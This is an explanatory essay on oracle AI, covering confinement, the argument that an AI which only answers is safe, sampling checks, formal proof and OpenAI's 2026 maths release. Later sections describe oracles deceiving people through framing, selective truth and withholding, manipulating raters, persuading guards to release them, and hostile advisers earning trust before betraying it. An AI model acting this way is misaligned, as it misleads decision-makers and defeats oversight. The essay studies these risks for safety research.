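# Oracle AI that only advises: its safety and its use by states

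## What an oracle AI is and how it differs from an agent

An oracle AI is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It gives a forecast, an explanation or a recommendation, and people decide what to do next. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since at least 2005, chiefly as a way to use a very capable machine without giving it direct power over anything. The idea has gained some practical interest because members of the public, officials and soldiers now ask chatbots for advice in an outwardly similar way.

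Oracle AI is proposed as a response to worries about superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at almost all intellectual work. Such a system could be very hard to stop if it pursued a goal that its makers had stated badly. People usually picture this danger as coming from an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, which rises with a system's intelligence, how strongly goals direct its behaviour, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. The paper's limiting case is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may think as well as anyone but cannot act on the world at all. An oracle is one step away from that case because the only action open to it is giving answers.

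Restricting a system to a narrow channel of questions and answers is called confinement, or boxing. The term "oracle" refers to the system's job rather than to these restrictions, so a public question-answering service could do an oracle's job with hardly any of them. Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI in a closed-off computer environment can affect things through the people who operate it.

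Most of the practical evidence on machine advice comes from language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. They underlie today's chatbots and most AI agents, so the same model can be used to answer questions or to take actions.

### The 2012 definition and where it came from

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the fullest early treatment of oracle AI. It defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The paper's conceptual architecture leaves open how the AI's mind works, but assumes that the AI runs on a limited physical substrate, such as one computer, that its operators can reset it, and that its background information comes from a read-only store.

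A limited substrate gives the operators a definite object to guard and to switch off. Resetting the system stops it from learning about its questioners over many sessions or spreading one scheme across many individually harmless answers. It also lets the operators put the same question twice to the same starting state and compare the answers. A read-only store avoids a live connection to an outside source, which would carry signals in both directions. The architecture restricts the system's channels but does not specify whether the system has goals, and much of the dispute about oracles has been over that question.

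The name was in use before the paper. In December 2005, Michael Wilson wrote on a mailing list about advanced AI that the oracle was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that "preferred" might be too strong. He sketched a goal for such a machine, which was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. This seemed easier to specify than the main alternative the list was discussing, which was to have a machine remake the world according to what humanity would want on reflection. Wilson also thought the oracle would be easier to build, but he objected that asking it for a plan of action lets the machine reshape the world through the questioner. He also thought it hopelessly naive to make such a machine generally available. Bostrom accepted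 that those who could ask the questions would be very powerful, but answered that somebody has to control the first general AI whatever form it takes.

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, contrary to a common assumption. A superintelligent answer is a tiny target in a huge space of possible outputs. To find it, the machine has to choose what information to gather and which methods to try, and he considered this goal-directed work whatever one calls it. Telling someone that it is 7:30 seems to involve no goal, yet you own a watch because you wanted one, and you turned your head to look at it. Yudkowsky argued that getting a machine to answer questions as its programmers meant them, and to do nothing else, is itself a large part of the problem of making AI safe. The proposal therefore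 saves less work than it appears to, though he did not say that an oracle was impossible.

The 2012 paper took a middle position. According to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, the paper cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs free to act. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then treated the oracle as one of several types of AI. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues returned to the question Yudkowsky had pressed, with a design they call Scientist AI, which is meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. Over those twenty years the emphasis moved from containing the machine to the process that produces its answers.

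The term "oracle" has another meaning in the theory of computation, where it is an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given class of problems, including problems that no program can solve. An oracle AI, by contrast, can give wrong answers. A reader of Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, complained that the two meanings clash.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

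Bostrom's book divides AI systems into four types, which it calls "castes". *Superintelligence 15* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarizes them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may be broad and long-range. A tool is a system that isn't built to pursue goals.

In a city that floods, an oracle tells the engineers where a barrier would hold, and they decide whether to build it. A genie builds the barrier when ordered to, then stops. A sovereign has ongoing responsibility for the city's safety and decides for itself whether to build a barrier, divert the river or move the residents. A tool is the simulation software that computes water levels for whatever barrier an engineer draws, and it has no goal of keeping the city dry.

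The castes differ less in power than this suggests. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom holds that each could more or less emulate the others, and that whoever can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI. An oracle could, for example, supply the design for a genie. The castes differ mainly in their approach to control. Bostrom gives the oracle an edge over the genie here, since anyone who plans to keep a genie under strong physical containment might as well give it no means of physical action and ask it for blueprints. However, he does not consider the ranking settled. Safety also depends on factors such as how much the outcome depends on one person, and whoever asks the questions can still misuse an oracle that works perfectly.

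Grace suggests that two scales underlie the castes: how far preferences drive the system's behaviour, and how much continuing say people have in what it does. This helps explain why writers classify oracles differently. Arbital lists them as a subtype of genie whose only task is to answer. Bostrom allows that an oracle might be a tool, or a full agent that can act only by answering. An oracle is defined by a limit on its output and a tool by its lack of goals, so a system can be either one without being the other. A pocket calculator is both. Bostrom uses it as an example of a narrow superintelligent oracle because it is better than anyone at arithmetic, and nobody worries about it because it does only arithmetic. Whether a very capable tool would remain a tool is disputed.

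### Predictors, question-answerers and advisers

Oracles also differ in what people ask of them. *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012), based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, divides goal-free oracles into predictors, question-answerers and advisers. A predictor takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over the data that may come next. A question-answerer gathers data from the world and computes an answer to a question it is given. An adviser addresses the specific question of what we ought to do.

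Muehlhauser's adviser has a demanding task, because a full answer to that question requires a full account of what people value. He concluded that many such proposals are either unsafe or as hard to build as an AI that can safely act freely. Advisers in ordinary use have a simpler task. They compare options that people are already considering against aims that people have already chosen, and recommend one. A general question-answerer becomes this kind of adviser when someone asks it, "Which of these should I do?"

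A related distinction concerns the form of the question. "What would happen if we closed the port?" asks for a prediction. "How can we stop the smuggling?" poses a problem. Write *a* for an action and *o* for an outcome. For a prediction, a person supplies *a* and the system returns *P(o | a)*, the probability of each outcome given that action. For a problem, the person supplies a goal, which amounts to a score *U(o)* for every outcome, and the system looks for the action with the highest expected score:

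*a\** = the action *a* that maximises Σ *P(o | a)* · *U(o)*, summed over all outcomes *o*.

People who ask an oracle for a prediction supply the options themselves, and the machine only predicts the consequences. If they ask it to solve a problem, it also searches for the options, and its answer depends on everything they forgot to include in *U*. In the standard example, someone asks for a cure for cancer and the machine gives a method of killing every cell in the body. Nobody would have proposed that treatment and asked the machine to predict its effects. Wilson's 2005 objection was to requests for plans, whereas Bostrom liked the idea of asking a superintelligence what would happen if we did various things.

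Asking only for predictions does not remove all the risk. Grace points out that a genie previewing its plans has to summarise, because the future is too large to describe in a short conversation, so the listener will catch a bad consequence only if the summary includes it. The same is true of predictions. The two forms also overlap in use, because a person who can get predictions easily can ask for ten thousand of them, one per option, and choose the option with the best predicted result. The person, or a short script, then carries out the maximisation in the formula.

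### Where advice ends and action begins

The definition is easy to apply to an AI whose only output is a printer in a locked room. Real systems are harder to classify. The classification mostly depends on who carries out the output, what the output may contain, and whether the system chooses its answers for the effects they will have.

Every useful answer has effects, so the distinction depends on whether those effects influenced the system's choice of answer. A system that selects answers for accuracy gives the same answer however the reader is likely to react, whereas one that selects answers for their consequences has to change its answer when the expected reaction changes. For example, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training two kinds of chess adviser, one aligned with the player's interest and one that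 gives deceptively bad advice so that the player loses. The player would not know which kind was giving the advice. Both kinds only send messages about the game and leave the player to move the pieces, so the player cannot tell them apart by the channel they use.

| Case | Who carries out the output | What it may contain | Chosen for its effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | Whoever plans around the weather | Figures of a fixed kind | No |
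| Chatbot whose code the user runs | The user's computer, on the user's order | Any text, including programs | In part |
| Chatbot that browses the web | The user, except for page requests, which the system sends | Any text, plus messages to outside computers | In part |
| System whose plan another program executes | The other program | Instructions in executable form | Yes, if it picks steps to reach a goal |
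| Target list that an officer approves in seconds | Armed forces, after approval | People or places to strike | Depends on what its designers optimised |

The weather service is the closest everyday thing to a pure oracle. Forecasters judge it by comparing its predictions with the weather that follows, and the weather does not depend on who reads the forecast.

Code is a difficult case because it is an answer that can be run. A user who reads and understands the code first is still the one deciding what to do, but if they run it unread, the chatbot is in effect acting through their computer. The last column reads "in part" because of how chatbots are trained. Bengio and colleagues name learning to predict how a text continues and learning to give answers that human raters will like as the two main forces that shape current general-purpose systems. The second trains a chatbot to have an effect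 on the reader, so even a chatbot with no tools falls somewhat short of an oracle that selects answers for accuracy alone.

Browsing the live web involves output as well as input, though many people would class it with reading. To fetch a page, the system must send a request to someone else's machine, at an address it may have composed itself. The address can carry information out, and some websites act on a request, for example by recording a vote or placing an order. The 2012 architecture would allow a stored copy of the web but not live access. Bengio and colleagues think internet access greatly widens a system's possible influence, and they note that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

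When another program executes an oracle's plan, no person decides whether to act on the answer. Bengio and colleagues describe how this turns even a system without goals into an agent. The program asks the system what one should do to achieve some aim, carries out the reply, reports what happened, and asks again. The system only answers questions, so on its own it could meet every clause of the 2012 definition, even though the two programs together pursue a goal in the world. Whether something is an oracle therefore depends on the whole arrangement and cannot be established by inspecting the model alone.

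The distinction between an oracle and an agent still matters when the oracle's advice is always followed, though some people conclude that it is empty in that case. A loop built around an accurate forecaster has whatever goal its builders gave it, and they can read the forecasts and stop. By contrast, a system that shapes its answers to bring about an outcome is working towards that outcome even without a loop.

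The target list is the hardest case because it is formally advice, and an officer with authority to refuse approves or rejects each entry. How much of the decision is the officer's depends on what he can check in the time he has. In a few seconds he can see that an entry is complete, but he can hardly weigh the evidence behind it. As a rough test, if almost no strikes would have gone differently without the officer, the system is effectively acting rather than advising. How closely officers check real targeting systems is an empirical question that can't be settled by looking at the formal chain of approval.

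### Which present systems come close

In 2014 a commenter on Grace's summary sorted existing products into Bostrom's castes. The commenter listed calculators, Google's search engine and decision-support software as oracles, industrial robots and GPS driving assistants as genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Most of this classification still holds, but the GPS assistant seems misplaced because it only advises the driver, who does the steering. Quillette (2024) gave ChatGPT as the example of an oracle and OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that could also take actions, as the example of genies.

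ChatGPT is no longer a good example of an oracle, since chatbots of its kind now routinely search the web and run code. A typical commercial chatbot fails to meet most of the requirements of the 2012 oracle architecture. Many copies of it run in large data centres, so its substrate is limited only loosely. Each new conversation starts from the same fixed model, which is a kind of reset, but features that carry memories between conversations undo it. Web search replaces the read-only store with a live connection. A chatbot with any tool that sends email or changes files is no longer restricted to answering questions.

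The existing systems closest to an oracle AI are narrower or simpler. They include weather models, chess engines that display their evaluation of a position, and programs that read a scan and report the probability of a tumour to a doctor. Among general systems, the closest is a language model that runs on a single disconnected computer, takes in and returns only text, and keeps no memory between sessions. It meets the four assumptions about channels, but how training has shaped its choice of answers remains an open question. Trading systems, self-driving cars and coding tools that edit files and run commands until a task is done are clearly agents. A coding agent may use the same language model as the disconnected computer. A short program that passes the model's text to a command line and returns the result to the model is enough to turn the disconnected system into an agent.

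## The argument that an AI which cannot act is safe

The case for oracles often comes down to the remark that a machine can't hurt anyone by talking, because somebody still has to do what it recommends. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI can do harm only by affecting the world.
2. An oracle affects the world only through its answers.
3. People decide whether to act on an answer.
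4. People can tell harmful answers from good ones.

If all four hold, an oracle can lead to harm only when somebody recognises a harmful answer and uses it anyway. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong grants that owners could use an oracle for selfish or destructive purposes. He also asks whether one would be dangerous even if its owners meant well, and concludes that confinement alone does not make a superintelligent AI safe.

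### Testing the premises

The premise that an AI cannot do harm without affecting the world seems true almost by definition. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* raises one exception, in which a machine might model people in such detail that the models themselves could suffer, and the harm would take place inside the computer.

The premise that an oracle affects the world only through its answers holds for a particular installation only as long as its operators keep it well confined. No computer is completely sealed, since it draws power, gives off heat and needs maintenance, so confinement aims to leave the system no side effects it could use. Armstrong thinks people probably know how to do most of this already, and he trusts crude barriers more than clever ones. A very capable machine might defeat a sophisticated electronic lock, but it can't break down a wall without limbs. However, a wall doesn't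 stop an employee from copying the system and connecting the copy to other software.

The argument depends mostly on what people do with the answers. People formally decide whether to act, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, can turn approval into a habit.

The number of people deciding also matters. Suppose an oracle gives a hundred readers a dangerous recipe, and each independently has a 1% chance of using it. The chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A public service is safe only if nearly all of its users decide well, but if a committee reads every answer before release, only the committee needs to decide well.

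Even careful people with plenty of time can refuse a harmful answer only if they recognise it. Armstrong imagines an oracle that supplies a brilliant technology with a flaw nobody can detect. An oracle might also persuade its readers that a bad plan is a good one, and a forecast can look accurate because people's belief in it made it come true. None of this requires a hostile machine, since an accidental flaw in a design nobody understands is just as hard to find as a deliberate one. The difficulty grows with the oracle's ability, because people want a superintelligent oracle for answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, which tend to be the ones they are least able to judge.

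### Why an oracle may still be safer than an agent

An oracle could fail this test and still be a better choice than an agent. Armstrong gives two arguments for that weaker claim, one about confinement and one about values.

Confinement removes the direct physical routes to harm. A superintelligent system with access to factories would have countless ways to escape its operators' control, and Armstrong considers closing these off a definite gain, even if the machine can still persuade people to release it. An agent with the same mind could do anything the oracle could do by sending messages, and could also act physically. Confining a system therefore gives it no new ways to do harm.

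This comparison assumes that people treat the two systems alike, which they may not. If an oracle's makers believe it is safe, they may build a more capable system than they would dare to build as an agent, give more people access to it, and check it less. The oracle could then be more dangerous in practice than the agent, although the same oracle would be more dangerous still if it had tools.

Armstrong's argument about values is more unusual. He says that groups with opposed outlooks, such as libertarians, communists, nationalists and religious groups, would each want a safe agent to carry most of their own values, so each would describe a different machine. But they could all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers questions accurately. He writes that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to a safe oracle, though it matters a great deal for a safe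 agent.

Armstrong uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, to estimate how much easier a safe oracle is to build than a safe agent. A complete description of what a group values would be extremely long, and the oracle's specification can leave it out. By this measure, a safe agent is many orders of magnitude harder to build, though he does not mean the estimate to be taken too literally. Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" is a short instruction, but mathematicians have been unable to do it for more than 150 years.

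The two clauses of the oracle's specification, that it stay confined and that it answer accurately, are also harder to define than they look. To tell a machine to stay confined, its programmers have to define the machine (including copies and near-copies of it), the box, and what counts as leaving. Armstrong points out that the definition must let waste heat leave the box but not a laser beam. Accuracy is hard to define because any oracle has to summarise, and a nationalist and a libertarian would disagree about which effects it could leave out.

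Armstrong concedes part of this. He says that giving an oracle a goal that provably prevents harm is not much simpler than doing so for an agent, and that anyone who managed it could most likely build a safe agent instead. The argument about values is therefore strongest for an oracle kept safe by outside limits and checks, because nobody has to write a perfect goal for it.

Even then, Hitler and Gandhi could accept the same standard of accuracy and ask the oracle very different questions. A shared standard would still be useful, because two rival governments could inspect an oracle against it without first deciding whose values the oracle should serve.

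### An oracle nobody dares switch off

In principle, operators who come to distrust an oracle can simply stop asking it questions. Armstrong objects that an oracle could become so important to the economy or society that nobody would dare turn it off, whatever it did.

Institutions could come to depend on an oracle AI without any scheming. A hospital, a power company and a finance ministry each start to use the oracle because its answers are better than their own. The staff who used to do the work retire, and nobody trains replacements. Each decision to follow the advice may be sensible, but together these decisions make the oracle very hard to do without.

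Operators who depend on an oracle can still refuse to use it, but they need far stronger evidence of danger before they do. Let *p* be the probability that the oracle has become dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do, and *C* the harm from losing it. Operators who weigh only these quantities will switch it off when *p* · *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If *C* is a hundredth of *H*, they will switch it off once they think *p* is above 1%. If dependence raises *C* to half of *H*, they will keep it running until they think *p* is above 50%.

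Keeping trained staff and older methods in reserve would hold *C* down, but it would mean paying people to do work that the oracle does better. Organisations under pressure to save money tend to cut such spending.

### Questions whose answers people can check

People who can't judge every answer can at least choose questions whose answers they can judge. The 2012 paper favors specific questions whose answers people can check, and whose results they can reverse if they turn out badly. It contrasts asking for a better bulldozer with asking for a new world economy.

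Engineers can test a new bulldozer on an empty site, measure how much earth it moves, take it apart, and go back to the old model if it disappoints them. They know what a bulldozer is for, so they will notice any part of the design that has nothing to do with moving earth. A new world economy cannot be tested in isolation. People would have to live in it for decades before its effects became clear, and they would struggle to separate those effects from everything else that happened meanwhile. By then, the institutions they might want back could be gone.

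An answer can meet one of these conditions without the others. Doctors can test a new vaccine in a trial, but nobody can take back an injection. A city can restore its old speed limit next month, though it may never learn exactly how the new one affected traffic. Reversibility is most useful where checking is slow, because people can act first and correct mistakes later. Even the bulldozer could have a flaw that appears only after years of use, so a cautious buyer would start with a few machines. A long series of small, reversible changes can also add up to a change that can't be undone.

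Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 is correct. A superintelligent oracle would be valuable for problems like this even if nobody trusted it. But people can check a forecast of rainfall ten years from now only by waiting, and even waiting may not show whether a country should have signed a treaty, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

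Much of what people hope for from a superintelligent adviser is answers to those difficult questions. An operator must either give them up to follow the bulldozer rule strictly, or relax the rule and rely on trust again.

### What a sample of checked answers can establish

People might base that trust on the oracle's record on easier questions. Armstrong proposes asking it only questions that people could solve themselves with enough time, then exhaustively checking a random selection of its answers. The checkers should draw the selection after the oracle has answered, because if it could work out which questions they meant to check, it could answer those carefully and mislead people on the rest. He rejects special test questions for the same reason.

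Suppose the checkers examine 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

An oracle with an error rate above 0.3% would therefore pass the test less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate. For a sample of *n* answers with no errors, this bound is about 3/*n*.

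The result is much less impressive for an adviser on dangerous technology than for a spelling checker, because an error rate of 0.3% still allows about 30 errors in 10,000 answers. To lower the bound to one in a million, the checkers would need to verify about three million answers exhaustively and find no mistakes.

An error rate also treats all errors alike. Suppose 9,999 out of 10,000 answers are perfect and one would lead to disaster. Checkers who examine 1,000 answers at random will miss the bad one nine times out of ten. Sampling is good at exposing a careless oracle, but it would probably miss a hostile one that waits to give a single misleading answer, which might be all it needs.

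Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of question from which the checkers drew their sample, so it does not cover questions people cannot check. An honest oracle may make more mistakes on those because they are harder, and a dishonest one could recognise that nobody will catch it.

For questions that humans cannot check, Armstrong suggests asking several different oracles and preventing them from communicating. A lie would then succeed only if they all told the same one. This protection depends heavily on how different the oracles are. If three oracles each had an independent 5% chance of giving a particular false answer, all three would give it about once in 8,000 questions. If a shared fault caused the error, they could all give it once in 20. Today's language models learn from much the same text by similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among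 the same number of independent models.

### Formal proof and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics allows a stronger check than any of these, because a computer can verify every step of a fully formal proof. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, proposed this as a practical starting point for work on safe oracles. They regarded computer algebra systems, the programs that solve equations and work out integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics. Such a program gives an answer without a proof. It may, for example, simplify *x*/*x* to 1 without stating the condition that *x* is not zero.

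By contrast, theorem provers accept only steps that follow strictly from stated axioms. The program can therefore verify every step, but writing a proof in this form is often harder than doing even the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. Sarma and Hay wanted to combine the two kinds of program. A flaw in a mathematical oracle may do no harm while people use it only for mathematics. If the oracle becomes part of a more capable system, the flaw could help that system give hard-to-verify answers and carry out a plan that the user doesn't notice.

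It doesn't matter who or what found a formal proof, or why. The reader has to trust only the program that checks it and the translation of the question into formal language.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased internal model. They fell into 372 families of related results. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. To the people involved, the model worked much like an oracle, since they put in a question and received a manuscript.

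Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the main results, or about 42%, came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 others, changing proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

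Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this figure doesn't measure the error rate because it counts only fatal errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worried most about the papers without a Lean proof. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how far to trust the model's unchecked work.

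The sign error also shows how mistakes can cluster when answers build on one another. A random sample would still measure the share of faulty papers in a finished batch, but it would be less reliable for predicting the share in the next batch.

Human checking did not keep up with the output. When OpenAI published a much smaller set of AI-generated proofs in August, it said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped to formalise them in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. With 722 manuscripts, much of that work fell to outsiders. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers close to his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician, Melissa Lee of Monash University, wrote that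 a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

Even a successful machine check can leave people unsure what it has verified. In September, OpenAI published a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that they did not match. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Either way, mathematicians who read the paper were not reading the argument that the computer had checked.

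Sarma and Hay note that engineers use theorem provers outside pure mathematics to verify critical software and computer hardware, where they can state exactly what the system must do. People can rarely state so exactly what an adviser's recommendation must do. A proof could establish that a ceasefire plan is the best option within a given model of the war, but not that the model is right.

Later in October, OpenAI said its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern particle physics. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that they wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. The committee could take its time because physicists already rely on the theory and its predictions match their data. But an official with a deadline might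 have to act before anyone had finished checking an AI's recommendation.

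## Manipulation through answers

An oracle with preferences about the world could choose its answers for their effects, so its misleading answers would all push people towards the outcome it prefers. A careless oracle's mistakes don't consistently favour one outcome, and many of them do little harm.

An oracle could acquire such preferences without anyone intending it. Suppose its makers reward it for every question it answers correctly. It then has a reason to encourage easy questions and to discourage people from switching it off, since both raise its score. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) examines systems that can act only by producing text and singles out two dangers of this kind. A system could manipulate the people who rate its answers into rating them higher, or it could persuade its guards to give it internet access or machinery. Researchers who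 hope to build an oracle without goals want to remove this motive.

### Misleading people without lying

Suppose a health minister asks an oracle which of two vaccines to buy. Vaccine A protects 900 people in every 1,000 and vaccine B protects 880. B's only factory is about to close. If the oracle wants the minister to buy B, it has several ways to bring that about:

- It can lie, and report that A protects only 800 people in 1,000.
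- It can tell a selective truth, by describing A's side effects at length and mentioning only B's low price.
- It can frame the figures, by reporting that A leaves 100 people in every 1,000 unprotected, whereas B protects 880.
- It can withhold something, by answering every question about how well B works and never mentioning the factory.

Checking each answer line by line would catch only the lie, because the other answers contain no false sentences. An oracle that says only true things therefore still has many ways to steer the minister's decision. The minister could demand the same figures for both vaccines in the same format, which would prevent the framing and much of the selection. But this wouldn't reveal that the factory was closing unless somebody had thought to ask about factories.

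Kenton and colleagues say a system deceives a person when its output, or its withholding of information, leads that person to act as if something false were true, and the action benefits the system. The benefit can simply be a better score on the objective its makers trained it to pursue. Requiring a benefit separates deception from ordinary error, which gains the system nothing. They adapted the definition from research on animal signals. Biologists leave out withholding because they don't usually expect the animals to cooperate, but people expect an adviser to cooperate.

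The definition doesn't require intent, which would be very hard to establish in a machine. Kenton and colleagues mention a negotiation program that learned to deceive by playing against itself, although nobody designed it to. Their definition of manipulation also covers bypassing someone's reasoning and putting pressure on them, for example by threatening to stop helping. They concede that this is very broad and could include a gruesome picture that puts people off smoking, but they would rather flag harmless cases than miss harmful ones.

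### Steering with yes, no and "undetermined"

An oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" cannot use framing or emotional appeals, but it can still steer people who ask it a series of questions. There are 2*ᵏ* possible series of *k* yes-or-no answers, so if people respond to each with a different course of action, the oracle can choose among that many courses. Ten questions allow 1,024 courses and twenty allow more than a million.

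In the extreme case, a user could extract a whole computer program by asking whether its first binary digit is 1, then its second, and so on. An ordinary committee has no reason to do this, and its questions limit the plans that the oracle can choose among. But if a government asks twenty questions about how to rebuild its power grid, each depending on the last answer, the oracle can choose among a great many plans, including some that the government would never have chosen knowingly.

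Checking answers leaves the oracle fewer possible courses. If people can verify *m* of the *k* answers, and the oracle has to answer those truthfully to avoid exposure, at most 2*ᵏ*⁻*ᵐ* courses remain. With twenty questions and fifteen verifiable answers, that is 32. Designers of low-bandwidth oracles, which may only choose from a short list of answers approved beforehand, also try to keep this number small.

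Resetting the oracle after each question gives only limited protection against manipulation, because the reset erases its plan but leaves its goal unchanged. The oracle may be able to infer from the next question how far the committee has moved toward that goal, and then work out the next step again.

"Undetermined" may be the safest answer for a dishonest oracle to give, even though it seems the most harmless. Events may eventually expose a false "yes" but will rarely expose a false "undetermined", because outsiders can't easily tell whether the oracle could have worked out the answer. A false "undetermined" can also defeat a proposal by sending it back for another year of study.

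### When to follow an adviser that may be hostile

People who distrust an oracle may still do better by listening to it. Miller and colleagues, who proposed the experiment with deceptive chess advisers, illustrate this with a game. A prize lies behind one of *N* doors, and the player may open only one. The oracle knows where the prize is, but the player has no idea. With probability *f*, the oracle is friendly and names the right door. Otherwise it is hostile and, in the simplest version, always names a wrong door.

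| What the player does | Chance of winning | With *N* = 4 and *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door the oracle names | *f* | 10% |
| Ignores the oracle and picks at random | 1/*N* | 25% |
| Picks at random among the other doors | (1 − *f*)/(*N* − 1) | 30% |

A player who avoids the named door can win only if the oracle is hostile, which has probability 1 − *f*. The prize is then behind one of the other *N* − 1 doors. Following the oracle is the better choice only if *f* is greater than 1/*N*. If *f* is less than 1/*N*, avoiding the named door is better than ignoring the oracle, because an oracle that always lies reveals a door that doesn't hide the prize.

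A hostile oracle that expects the player to avoid its door would change its answers. It could name the right door just often enough to make its advice worthless, which in the example is one time in six. The named door would then hide the prize with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25, the same as every other door, and the player would win 25% of the time whatever they did. The oracle can't reduce the player's chances below 25%, because the player can always ignore it.

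An oracle can be less trustworthy and still be worth following when the question is harder. If only one of a thousand doors wins, it makes sense to follow an oracle that is 99% likely to be hostile, since a 1% chance of winning is ten times better than a random guess. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about a chess player in a nearly hopeless position, who has little to lose by taking an oracle's advice.

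This reasoning fails if a wrong answer can do more harm than leaving the question unanswered. Suppose the hostile oracle can send the player to a trap that costs *L* times what the prize is worth, and the player is free to walk away. Following the oracle then pays only if

*f* − (1 − *f*) · *L* > 0, which means *f* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If the trap costs twenty times the value of the prize, *f* has to be above 95%.

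A good record may not help the player reach that level of confidence. In another of Miller and colleagues' games, the player opens two doors in turn and gets advice before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle names the great prize first. A hostile one won't, because that would defeat its purpose. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the next piece of advice. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because the two kinds of oracle behave differently and the player can tell them apart.

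Miller and colleagues then add a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will now direct the player to the great prize to gain trust, and then to the trap. Because a hostile oracle can copy anything a friendly one does to prove itself, years of good advice on small matters are weak evidence that an oracle can be trusted on a matter important enough for a hostile oracle to wait for.

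### Chess advisers that want the player to lose

Doors are too simple to show how a player might judge advice on its merits. Chess is a better test because a player can understand part of a stronger player's reasoning. Miller and colleagues proposed training four programs together: a player, a friendly adviser, a hostile adviser, and an opponent that doesn't know about the advisers. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep it or switch to the adviser's, so the researchers could see whether the advice affected its choice.

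The most important result would be the value of *f* below which the player stops listening altogether. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%, because people would need more confidence in an oracle before it could be of any use to them. Miller and colleagues also suggested using chess to test counterfactual oracles, which are rewarded only when nobody reads their answer.

The hostile adviser has to find moves that look good but fail several turns later. If it builds trust with too many strong moves, the player may reach a position good enough to win without help. The friendly adviser has to find moves that are good and also look good to the player. The best move in a chess position can look very strange to a human, and a player who distrusts the adviser may reject it, so even an honest adviser may have to recommend a weaker move that the player will accept.

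Miller and colleagues warn that success at this game could make AI developers overconfident about handling a much more powerful oracle. The research could also produce dangerous material. If the player were designing bridges in a simulation, a hostile adviser would look for a design with a fatal flaw that nobody could see, and an engineer might later find the plans and build the bridge.

*Deception Chess* (2023), by a LessWrong contributor who writes as Zane, describes a small version of the experiment with people as advisers. Three stronger players advised Alex, a weak player, in a game against a chess program. One was honest and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. Alex won. He concentrated on judging the moves and avoided positions that looked risky, and he found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one.

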